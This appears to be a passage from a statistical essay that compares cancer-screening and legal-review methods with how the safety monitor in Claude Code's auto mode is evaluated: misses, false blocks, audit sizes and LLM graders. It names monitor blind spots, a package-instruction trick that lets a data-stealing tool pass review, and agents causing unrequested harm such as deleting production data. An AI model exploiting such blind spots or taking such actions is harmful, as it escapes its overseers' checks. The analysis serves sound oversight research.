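For the same programme, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for each of the two readers and 60 minutes for a radiologist to assess a woman who has been called back. Leaving an examination unread therefore saves two minutes, or 1/30 of the radiologist time a false alarm takes. Counting only radiologist time, that saving justifies clearing half the examinations but not going on to 70%.

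The one-minute allowance is deliberately generous. The average measured reading took 41 seconds, which lowers the value to 1/44, and the median took 25 seconds, which lowers it to 1/72. Images that software would clear are probably among the quicker ones to read. A false alarm also does more harm than taking up an hour of a radiologist's time, since it frightens the woman and may put her off future screening. If the total harm is more than 1.7 times the loss of that hour, the saved time doesn't make up for the deficit even with the one-minute allowance.

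The trade-off is easier to judge in hours. Clearing half the examinations would save about 2,050 hours of reading and 680 hours of needless assessments, but would miss 17 cancers. That is 160 hours saved for each cancer missed, or about 90 if a reading takes 25 seconds. A programme with enough radiologists would probably spend 160 hours to find a cancer, but one with a long waiting list of women who have found a lump might find more cancers by spending those hours on those women.

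Software can save only a limited amount of reading time, however. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading every screening mammogram in Norway takes 6.5 full-time radiologists, or 9% of the workforce at the breast centres. Assessing the 3.2% of women who are called back takes nearly as many. If software raised the callback rate to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than replacing one of the two readers would save.

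### Cost models and who sets the price

Health economists have estimated the costs of both misses and false alarms. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (2025) compares the cost of three strategies for reading mammograms. The ASCO Post's *Collaborative Strategy Involving AI Human Task Sharing Could Help Minimize Mammogram Costs* describes them: radiologists read everything, software reads everything, or software clears low-risk mammograms and passes the rest to radiologists. The third strategy cost the least, 17.5% to 30.1% less than using radiologists alone.

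Other models measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* includes a scenario in which software alone reads low-risk mammograms and one radiologist reads the others. This scenario saves €29,376 in screening costs and gains 5.2 QALYs. Having one radiologist and the software read every mammogram saves €8,439 and gains 8.8 QALYs. Letting software alone read the low-risk mammograms thus saves €20,937 more but gives up 3.6 QALYs, a saving of about €5,800 for each QALY lost. That figure leaves out the cost of treating cancers.

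*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British study, values a QALY at £20,000. At anything near that figure, the Swedish rule-out scenario is poor value compared with keeping one radiologist on every mammogram. In the British model, however, replacing both readers with software is better value at £20,000 per QALY than replacing one. It saves £129 more per woman and loses only about 0.0001 more QALYs, worth £2. A QALY would have to be worth about £1.3 million to reverse that ranking.

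In such models, whoever sets the price of a QALY decides how bad a missed cancer is. Bernstein and colleagues would have a wider group decide, weighing patients' preferences, the law, the supply of radiologists and each institution's tolerance of risk. They suggest to regulators a rule of no net increase in missed cancers. This rule doesn't require a price, but the share of mammograms that software could clear under it depends heavily on how much radiologists improve. The San Francisco software could clear about 21% of mammograms if radiologists caught 10% of the cancers they now miss among the remaining images, and about 53% if they caught 70%.

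### The weight implied by auto mode

The same kind of inference applies to Anthropic's choices in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic chose to have a classifier, and the full system catches 83% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. With Q harmless actions per dangerous one, this is better than no monitor if a missed dangerous action is more than about 0.005 × Q times as bad as a false block. Anthropic also chose to include a second stage, which by the earlier calculation is worth having only if a missed dangerous action is less than about 0.78 × Q times as bad as a false block.

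| Share of actions that are dangerous | Classifier worth having if U is above | Second stage worth having if U is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 7,800 |

Anthropic's choices are therefore compatible with a very wide range of weights, even for a known prevalence, and nobody has published the prevalence.

The 0.78 is also uncertain, because it depends on the five or six of Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions that the first stage caught and the second released. The 95% interval for five out of 52 is about 3% to 21%, so if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the upper limit could be anywhere from 390 to 2,500. On Anthropic's synthetic examples of data leaks, where the second stage released a smaller share, the limit would be about 2,080.

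Whether 780 is high or low depends on how much harm a false block does, which Anthropic puts at "a single retry". If a retry wastes ten seconds, 780 retries waste a little over two hours, and 7,800 waste almost 22. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth having if an average miss does less than about two hours' worth of damage. Restoring a deleted branch might take less time than that, but restoring a live database could take much more.

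False blocks also do more harm as they accumulate, which the utility formula doesn't account for. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless calls, so it would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 harmless calls. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. A user who is interrupted too often may also switch off permission checks, leaving all later actions unchecked. If false blocks drive even a few users to do that, the second stage may prevent more harm than it lets through.

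Anthropic has evidently weighed misses against false blocks. It reports trying to reduce the misses by changing the classifier's instructions without finding a fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains", which presupposes some view of how many extra false blocks are acceptable to prevent one miss. Customers can edit the lists of trusted systems, forbidden actions and exceptions, but the instructions for weighing the evidence are the same for everyone.

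### When a few misses do most of the harm

An average works badly when harms are very unequal. Suppose that for 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, a miss is as bad as 50 false blocks, and for the hundredth it is as bad as 100,000. The average miss is then as bad as about 1,050 false blocks, and the one severe action accounts for 95% of that figure.

A sample of 52 dangerous actions has a 59% chance of containing no severe ones. An evaluator with such a sample would estimate that a miss is on average 50 times as bad as a false alarm and, assuming that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, would keep auto mode's second stage. If the sample contained one severe action, the estimate would be about 1,970 times, and the evaluator would remove the stage.

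Even the true average could lead to the wrong decision, because the decision should depend on how severe the actions released by the second stage are. If the stage releases only minor ones, each extra miss is as bad as 50 false blocks, and the stage is well worth having. If it releases severe and minor ones at the same rate, each extra miss is as bad as 1,050 false blocks on average, and the stage does more harm than good.

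One response is to divide dangerous actions into severity classes, each with its own prevalence, relative utility and sensitivity. The gain from the monitor is then prevalence × sensitivity × relative utility, summed over the classes, minus the share of all actions that are false alarms. This needs more data, and the class that matters most has the fewest real examples. Testers can write synthetic cases to measure sensitivity in that class, but they can't use them to estimate how common such actions are.

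Another response is to block a whole category, such as deleting a live database, without judging each case. Expected utility can justify this, because blocking everything in a category is better than allowing everything if the odds against harm are lower than the relative utility. If one such deletion in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, a ban is better than no check. A ban also requires no estimate of the classifier's sensitivity, provided software can reliably recognise the category. A good classifier could do better than a ban by letting the legitimate deletions through.

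Auto mode has more than twenty block rules, including ones against mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data outside the company. The classifier can still allow an action that these rules cover if an exception applies or the user has consented. A ban without a consent exception would have prevented most of the misses that Anthropic examined, but it would also have blocked every similar action that the user wanted.

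A ban has to apply to a kind of action, not a possible outcome. Almost any command has a tiny chance of causing a disaster, so a monitor that gave disasters infinite weight would have to block almost every command.

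## What can flagged cases alone tell us?

Applying a relative utility requires counts, and usually nobody counts the harmful cases that a workflow clears. But comparing two workflows requires less information than measuring either one. If both judge the same cases and somebody verifies every case that either acts on, an evaluator can tell which has the higher sensitivity, which raises more false alarms and which has the higher expected utility. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the cases that both clear are harmful.

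### Comparing without counting the misses

Suppose a clinic reads the same 100,000 mammograms with an old and a new workflow, and examines every woman either one flags. The old workflow catches 600 cancers and raises 6,000 false alarms, while the new one catches 630 cancers and raises 9,000 false alarms.

1. Let D be the unknown number of women with cancer. The sensitivities are 600 / D and 630 / D, so D cancels, and the new workflow's sensitivity is 1.05 times the old one's.
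2. The number of healthy women, 100,000 − D, cancels in the same way. The new workflow's false-positive rate is 1.5 times the old one's.
3. With relative utility U, the new workflow gains 30 × U points and loses 3,000. The value of letting everybody go cancels, as before, so the new workflow is better if U is above 100.

The contributions of women whom both workflows call back also cancel in step 3, so an evaluator who wants only the difference in utility can verify just the cases on which the workflows disagree.

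Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues published the result for the two ratios in 1987. They tested whether a difference in sensitivity could be due to chance with McNemar's test, which compares the number of cancers that only one test caught with the number that only the other caught. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) developed a regression method for checking whether the ratios differ between groups, such as younger and older women.

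In *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) derived a confidence interval for the trade-off in step 3, the number of extra false positives per extra true positive (here 100). They warned that this number applies only to the population studied. If cancer were half as common, the new workflow would find 15 more cancers for about the same 3,000 extra false alarms, or 200 per cancer. At a relative utility of 162, the new workflow would be better than the old one in the original population but worse where cancer is half as common.

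The absolute figures remain unknown. The table shows two values of D that fit the clinic's records equally well:

| | If 700 women have cancer | If 1,400 do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, old and new | 85.7%, 90.0% | 42.9%, 45.0% |
| Specificity, old and new | 94.0%, 90.9% | 93.9%, 90.9% |
| Cancers the new workflow misses | 70 | 770 |
| Negative predictive value, new | 99.92% | 99.15% |

Specificity hardly changes, because healthy women are the great majority either way. Samuelson and Abbey (2016) used this to show that a rough guess at prevalence is enough to compare specificities when disease is rare. They also showed that the ratio of two expected utilities, each measured as the gain over calling nobody back, can be calculated without knowing prevalence. In the example, this ratio is 1.02 at a relative utility of 162. A rough guess isn't enough to estimate sensitivity, because the estimate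 halves when the guess doubles.

Sensitivity calculated only from verified cases can be badly wrong. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a test that catches 80 of the 100 diseased people in a group of 1,000. If researchers verify every positive but only a tenth of the negatives, they find two of the 20 missed cases, and sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, instead of 80%. In a real study of a heart test, doctors verified 78 of 487 patients, and sensitivity among those patients was 74%. The estimate falls to 24% when corrected on the assumption that the doctors chose whom to verify by test result alone. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with any sensitivity from about 10% to 83%.

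The cancellation also works only at the threshold that triggered verification. Drawing a full ROC curve requires lower thresholds too, and many patients who test positive at those thresholds never had a biopsy. Trials usually count such patients as healthy unless symptoms appear later. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, calculated that this can inflate sensitivity by different amounts for the two tests, enough to give the worse test the larger area under the curve.

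Verification must also be reliable, which is a problem if another AI model does it. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a language model that labelled sessions as successes or failures was right 81.56% of the time. Suppose two monitors each block 1,000 actions, and 100 of the actions blocked by the first are dangerous, compared with 50 of those blocked by the second. A labeller that correctly labels 82% of dangerous actions and 82% of harmless ones would count 244 and 212 dangerous actions, so the ratio of the monitors' sensitivities would appear to be 1.15 instead of 2.

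### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic has compared Claude Code's auto mode with human approval on the same commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode blocked 937 of these commands and the testers blocked 143. Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked six. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

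| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode's sensitivity is 6.55 times the testers' (937 / 143), with a 95% interval from about 5.6 to 7.6. Neither the ratio nor the interval depends on the 110 commands that both missed, but the individual sensitivities do. If nobody had known about those 110, the sensitivities would have appeared to be 99.4% and 15.2% instead of 89.0% and 13.6%.

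The ratio depends on how long people have been working. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat, so auto mode went from about five times as sensitive as the testers to about 18 times. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and people working on their own projects may be more careful.

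The study can't show which workflow has the higher expected utility, because Anthropic doesn't report how their false alarms compare. A monitor that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones and been 7.4 times as sensitive as the testers. To complete the comparison, Anthropic would need to count how many ordinary prompts in the same sessions the testers refused and how many auto mode would have blocked.

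Figures from real use can't replace that count. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's prompts, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of real calls in the March test, but we can't infer from these rates that auto mode raises fewer false alarms as well. Users can reject a harmless command because they have changed their minds about the task. The classifier also checks many calls that would never have produced a prompt, since auto mode suspends users' broadest permission rules.

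### Estimating what both missed

In ordinary use nobody plants the dangerous commands, so nobody knows how many both reviewers miss. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates that number from the overlap between the commands each reviewer catches. If researchers mark 100 fish, release them and later find marks on a fifth of the fish they catch, they infer that the lake holds about 500.

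The same reasoning works on two lists of cases. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses official and church records to estimate how many deaths are missing from both. If a is the number of deaths in both lists, and b and c are the numbers in only the first and only the second, the estimate is b × c / a. *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening* (Goldberg and Wittes, 1978) adapts the method for screening programmes that don't fully follow up the people who test negative. The method needs at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. Goldberg and Wittes tried it on a breast cancer screening programme that did follow up everyone it screened, and concluded that the long-term results supported the method.

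In the tester study, the method estimates 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35, joint misses, but there were 110. It therefore estimates auto mode's sensitivity at 96%, but the actual figure was 89%. The usual 95% interval for the number of joint misses is about 4 to 65, so chance doesn't explain the error.

The method fails here because it treats the testers' catches as a fair sample of all dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers blocked, or 96%, but only 800 of the 910 that testers approved, or 88%. The commands that testers caught were also easier for the classifier to catch. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists as a standard assumption that every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source.

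Suppose that 700 of 1,000 dangerous commands are obvious and 300 are subtle. People stop 19% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, while a monitor stops 96% of the obvious ones and 73% of the subtle ones. The monitor's overall sensitivity is 89%. But people stop only obvious commands, so the monitor also stops 96% of the commands that people stop. Capture-recapture would treat that 96% as the monitor's overall sensitivity and estimate that people and the monitor both missed about 32 commands. The real number would be 104, including 81 subtle ones.

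The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's study, gives an example of a command that could get past any reviewer. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, and the tool that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks routine because the danger is inside the tool. If a person and a classifier both judged the command by its text, they would probably both approve it, and it would appear on neither list.

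Statisticians can measure the dependence between two reviewers with an odds ratio. In the study, the odds that auto mode blocked a command were 137 to 6 if the tester had blocked it and 800 to 110 if not, so the odds ratio was 3.1. Capture-recapture assumes an odds ratio of 1. Every row in this table fits the 137, 800 and 6 exactly:

| Assumed odds ratio | Joint misses | Auto mode's sensitivity | Testers' sensitivity | Ratio of sensitivities |
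|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 97.6% | 14.9% | 6.55 |
| 1 | 35 | 95.8% | 14.6% | 6.55 |
| 3.1 (the true value) | 110 | 89.0% | 13.6% | 6.55 |
| 10 | 350 | 72.4% | 11.1% | 6.55 |

The flagged commands alone can't show which row is right. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) prove that any estimate of the number of unseen cases rests on an assumption about how they relate to the seen ones, and that the data can't test this assumption. If nobody can justify an assumption for the data at hand, they recommend publishing no estimate.

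Researchers often suggest adding a third source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that sources that tend to record the same cases lead to underestimates, and recommends using at least three. With three sources, a statistician can estimate the dependence between each pair, but must still make an assumption about the cases missing from all three.

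For AI agents, the obvious extra source is another model, but it would probably miss some of the same cases as the monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and question difficulty didn't explain much of the trend. These results come from test questions, and models' errors on dangerous commands might follow a different pattern. But if the pattern holds, estimates will understate joint misses by more as the models improve.

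The two sources are independent if the second is a random sample of all cases, drawn without regard to what the first found. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) develops this design, which is in effect a random audit.

### When nobody reads the cleared cases

All these comparisons require both workflows to judge every case. Once a classifier is in use and nobody reads the cases it clears, the records no longer show which of those cases a human would have caught.

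Suppose the testers had seen only the 937 commands that auto mode flagged. If they had decided as before, they would have blocked 137, and the six that only they caught would have run. Auto mode would have made this workflow slightly worse than the testers alone, but no one could have learned that from the records. A reader could count the 137 dangerous commands the testers blocked, but couldn't tell whether they would have blocked zero or 1,000 more without auto mode.

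In Yala's American mammography study, radiologists had already read every image, so researchers could see that the 190 callbacks the software removed included one cancer. In live use, the clinic would have seen its callbacks fall by 190 without knowing how many of them were cancers. At a relative utility of 162, the software is an improvement if it missed one cancer but does harm if it missed two.

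One way around this is to assign people at random to two groups, each with its own workflow, and verify the positives in both. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* that Schatzkin's ratios still hold if the disease is equally common in both groups. With groups of equal size, the ratio of cancers detected estimates the ratio of sensitivities, and nobody has to read the cleared cases.

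Comparing separate groups adds a great deal of noise. When the Norwegian researchers replayed their 122,969 old readings with half the examinations cleared, they could count exactly 17 lost detections because the same women appeared in both workflows. With two separate groups of that size, the difference in detected cancers would have a standard error of about 39, so a loss of 17 couldn't be distinguished from chance.

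The groups may also stop being comparable. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss a cervical screening trial in which some women collected their own samples and others had to visit a provider. More women withdrew from the provider group. If those who withdrew had a higher risk of disease, as women who avoid screening often do, fewer cases remained in the provider group, and its test looked less sensitive than it was.

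When two groups are each given a different test, one proposed correction is to give everyone who tests positive the other test as well. Suppose the new test detects 90% of the cases that the old test found in its group, and the old test detects 60% of the cases that the new test found in the other group. The new test is then 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, times as sensitive as the old one, even if one group contains more disease. Each percentage is the share of diseased people whom both tests detect, divided by the sensitivity of the test given first, so dividing one percentage by the other cancels that share and leaves the ratio of the two sensitivities. A developer with two monitors serving different users could do the same by running each monitor on the other's verified blocks. This assumes that the dangerous actions in the two groups are equally easy to detect.

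### Equal escalation rates, different harm

Some monitoring records contain only the number of escalations, with no verification at all. Consider three monitors that each judge the same 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. Suppose a reviewer stops every dangerous action that reaches them, and every escalation of a harmless action costs one false alarm. With a relative utility of 100, the results could be:

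| Monitor | Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Sensitivity | Gain over no monitor, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 18 | 90% | 1,718 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0% | −100 |
| C | 50 | 19 | 95% | 1,869 |

A and B have the same escalation rate, but A catches nearly all the harm and B catches none. C escalates half as often as A and is better. A developer who sees the rate halve after an update can't tell whether the monitor has stopped raising false alarms, the monitor has stopped recognising a kind of attack, or the agent has become less likely to attempt dangerous actions.

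The share of actions a monitor flags limits how high its sensitivity can be, because it can't catch more dangerous actions than it flags. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the monitor flags seven, its sensitivity is at most 70%. But if it flags more actions than there are dangerous ones, its sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

Screening programmes have similar difficulty identifying clinics that miss too many cancers. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* (2025) sorts the programmes' measures by whether they estimate true positives, missed cases or both. An unverified escalation rate estimates neither, because it counts true and false positives together.

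### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

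These are shares of flagged sessions. How common serious harm is across all sessions also depends on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode, and Anthropic doesn't publish that. The table gives invented flag rates for 100,000 sessions in each mode:

| | Sessions flagged | Flagged sessions with serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 24 |
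| Auto mode, flagged three times as often | 3,000 | 72 |

If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as other sessions, it has found more serious harm per session in auto mode. It might flag them more often because auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, so each session has more chances to be flagged. If it flags them less often than other sessions, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published figures suggest.

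The pipeline presumably misses some harmful sessions too. If it flagged 80% of the seriously harmful sessions under manual approval but only 30% of those in auto mode, the 63 and 24 in the table would represent about 79 and 80 harmful sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

Users also choose which mode to work in. Anthropic advises them to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice do their riskiest work under manual approval, which would raise the 6.3% even if both workflows were equally good at stopping harm.

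People don't see every command under "manual approval" either. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The 6.3% figure is therefore for manual approval as people use it, whereas the tester study measured decisions on prompts that people saw.

Errors by the grading model could hide part of a real difference. If it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of the harmless sessions in both groups and missed none of the real cases, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a ratio of more than 10 instead of 2.6. If it made such errors more often on manual sessions than on auto mode sessions, they could instead account for part of the measured difference. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used could check a sample from both groups.

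## How many cleared cases must be audited to find the misses?

Capture-recapture depends on an assumption about the harmful cases that nobody caught. Auditors replace that assumption with data by drawing cleared cases at random and determining whether each one was harmful. How many cases they need depends on how rare misses are and what they want to show. A few thousand labels can be enough to decide whether a monitor should flag more actions, but showing that it catches 90% of the dangerous ones can take millions.

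### Scaling up from a sample

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example from cancer screening. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients and normal in the other 400. Doctors biopsy 75 of the abnormal group and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 of the normal group and find five cancers.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Like other estimates from verified patients alone, that figure is too high, a distortion that statisticians call verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983:

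1. In the abnormal group, 50 of the 75 biopsies found cancer, so the whole group of 100 has about 67 cancers.
2. In the normal group, 5 of the 40 biopsies found cancer, so the whole group of 400 has about 50.
3. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%.

The same steps raise specificity from 58% to 91%. As Alonzo points out, predictive values need no correction, because each describes patients with the same test result.

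The correction assumes that the patients who had the definitive test are typical of everyone with the same scan result. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom only 471 had the definitive test. Among those 471, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases of heart disease, or 97.5%. The correction lowers this to about 82%. But suppose that, among patients with normal scans, doctors were three times as likely to send a diseased patient for the definitive test as a healthy one. The normal group would then contain about 52 diseased patients, not the 144 the correction implies, and sensitivity would be about 93%. Auditing a random sample of cleared cases, rather than the ones that look suspicious, removes this doubt.

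### A handful of misses decides the estimate

Even a random sample gives a poor estimate if it contains few misses. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers among the 40 biopsies in the normal group. Each one stands for ten patients:

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies | Estimated misses among all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
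| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Chance alone could produce much of this range. The 95% interval for 5 cancers in 40 biopsies runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from about 80% down to 38%.

Published studies have the same problem. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after verifying 122 of 435 women and finding no misses. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have reduced this to 70%. In a heart study with 32 misses among 1,853 verified patients, the estimate was 65%. Finding 25 or 40 misses instead would have moved it only to 68% or 62%.

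In their simulations of 5,000 patients, the number of misses found mattered more than the number of patients given the definitive test. When 10% of patients had the test and low scorers had a fair chance of being among them, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 93% of the time. When 60% had the test but almost none of them were low scorers, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 67% of the time.

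### Ten million cleared actions

Suppose a monitor has cleared 10 million actions, and people have confirmed that 100 of its blocks stopped something dangerous. An auditor draws 3,000 cleared actions at random and finds them all harmless. If a share s of cleared actions is dangerous, the chance of n harmless draws in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when s is about 3 / n. The 95% upper limit on s is therefore about 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 misses among the 10 million cleared actions. With 100 confirmed detections, the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 1% to 100%.

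A poor monitor could easily pass such an audit. If it caught half of the dangerous actions, there would be 100 misses among the 10 million, and 97% of audits this size would find none. If it caught only a tenth, 76% of audits would still find none.

To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, the auditor has to rule out 12 or more misses. By the 3 / n rule, that takes a clean audit of about 2.7 million actions. The rule treats each draw as independent, but an auditor who never draws the same action twice gradually uses up the pool, which reduces the number to about 2.2 million:

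| Size of clean audit | Misses still possible | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 300,000 | 98 | 51% |
| 2.2 million | 11 | 90% |

At one minute per action, auditing the sample in the last row would take about 20 years of full-time work. If the sample contained even one miss, the audit would need to be larger.

More traffic doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, which is roughly 27 times the number of cleared actions per confirmed detection, here 27 × 100,000, or 2.7 million. If the monitor clears ten times as many actions and stops ten times as many dangerous ones, that number stays the same. In breast screening, the radiologists in the 100,000-woman table found one cancer for every 147 women they cleared, so the same formula gives only about 4,000 women. At that table's rate of missed cancers, though, an audit of 4,000 would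 probably find about three missed cancers.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that to rule out m misses among N cleared cases when there are none, an auditor needs on the order of N / m labels, however they sample. This holds even if they also label every flagged case and choose each draw based on earlier labels. Labels on flagged cases alone can't put any useful limit on the number of misses. The proof covers audits whose guarantee holds wherever the misses are, so an auditor can save labels only by accepting an estimate without that guarantee, or by assuming something about where the misses are or what they look like.

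### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers have audited cleared cases for years. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, and software or search terms discard most of the collection before anyone reads it. In an elusion test, people review a random sample of the "null set", which Sidley, a law firm, describes as the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers judged not responsive.

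*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes "an odd fixation" on sampling 2,399 documents, and explains that this customary sample is large enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the discarded pile to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. That margin is wide when the pile is large and relevant documents are rare.

A patent dispute over neck-worn fans shows how uncertain sensitivity can remain after such a test. According to the decision published by FindLaw, one company, Deal Genius, had a null set of 590,706 documents. Its reviewers read a sample of 2,397 and found two that it should have handed over. Scaled to the full set, that is about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780. If the original review had found 5,000 responsive documents, its sensitivity would be between 74% and 99%. If it had found 500, the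 range would be 22% to 89%.

Reviewers may also overlook misses. ACEDS, an association of legal discovery specialists, lists among the sources of error the bias that arises when reviewers know that every document has already been judged irrelevant. One remedy is to mix in flagged documents without labelling them. The same bias could affect people who audit an agent's commands. If auditors recognise only 70% of dangerous actions, an audit of 3,000 that finds no misses could still leave up to about 14,000, instead of 10,000. If they were no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, it could leave up to about 73,000.

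### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most classifiers give a score, and the cases they only just cleared are probably more dangerous than the rest. An auditor can sample those more heavily and correct for it afterwards:

1. Divide the cleared cases into groups by score.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, with a larger share from the suspicious ones.
3. Multiply the misses found in each group by the size of the group divided by the size of its sample, and add up the results.

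Suppose that 100 of the 10 million cleared actions are dangerous, and that 90 of those are among the 100,000 actions closest to the threshold. An auditor who can label 100,000 actions could draw them at random from all 10 million, or draw half at random from the group closest to the threshold and half from the other 9.9 million. Both methods estimate the number of misses correctly on average, but the standard error is about 100 misses for the first and about 45 for the second. The first method would need nearly five times as many labels to be as precise as the second.

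Savings of this size also occur in practice. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares methods on a company's private dataset with 2,500 labels. Sampling by group reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.4 relative to random sampling. Importance sampling, which bases each case's chance of selection on its score, reduced it by a factor of up to 4.9. An earlier paper on rare positives, *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), also describes importance sampling as generally more effective than sampling by group.

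The divided audit is weakest far from the threshold, where it labels only a small share of cases. In the example, 95% of audits would find none of the ten dangerous actions there. The other 5% would usually find one, which would add 198 to the estimated number of misses. The divided audit also gives a weaker guarantee than a random one. If the 50,000 labels far from the threshold turn up no misses, there could still be about 590 there, whereas a random audit of 100,000 cases that found none would limit the total to about 300.

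An AI monitor may also never have scored some of the unsafe actions. In Ji and colleagues' test of Claude Code, 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that auto mode allowed were file edits that its classifier never reviewed. Sampling by score would miss all of them, so an auditor has to sample unreviewed actions separately.

### Using a model as the grader

A language model can label all 10 million cleared actions, but a small error rate produces many errors at that scale. Suppose the monitor has 100 confirmed detections and missed another 100 dangerous actions, so its true sensitivity is 50%. If the model recognises 90% of the misses and is right about 99.9% of the harmless actions, it will label 90 real misses and about 10,000 harmless actions as dangerous. Counting all of these as misses would put the monitor's sensitivity at about 1%. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help unless the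 evaluator knows the model's specificity almost perfectly, because an error of 0.001 percentage points in that specificity changes the count by 100.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a grader with a sample that humans have labelled:

1. The grader labels every action, giving an estimated share of dangerous ones.
2. Humans label a random sample of the same actions.
3. In that sample, the evaluator subtracts the humans' share from the grader's share. The difference is the grader's average error.
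4. The evaluator subtracts this error from the grader's overall share.

The result is right on average however bad the grader is, but it may be very imprecise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for the variance. With this example's numbers and 100,000 human labels, the formula gives a standard error of about 1,000 misses, compared with about 100 if we ignore the grader and use only the human labels. The error is larger with the grader because the sample contains about 100 of its false alarms, give or take 10, and scaling up multiplies that variation by 100.

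The grader helps in this way only if it marks fewer harmless actions than dangerous ones, which here would require a specificity above 99.999%. The evaluator could give the grader's labels less weight, but even the best weight would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

The same grader is much more useful for deciding which actions humans should read. If reviewers check all 10,090 actions that it marks, they find the 90 misses. They can spend the remaining 89,910 labels on a random sample of the unmarked actions, which reduces the standard error to about 33. The 90 confirmed misses also show that the monitor's sensitivity is at most 53%. Fairly few labels can therefore show that a monitor is bad, but showing that it is good takes many more, because even if the random sample contains no misses, the unmarked actions could contain about another 330.

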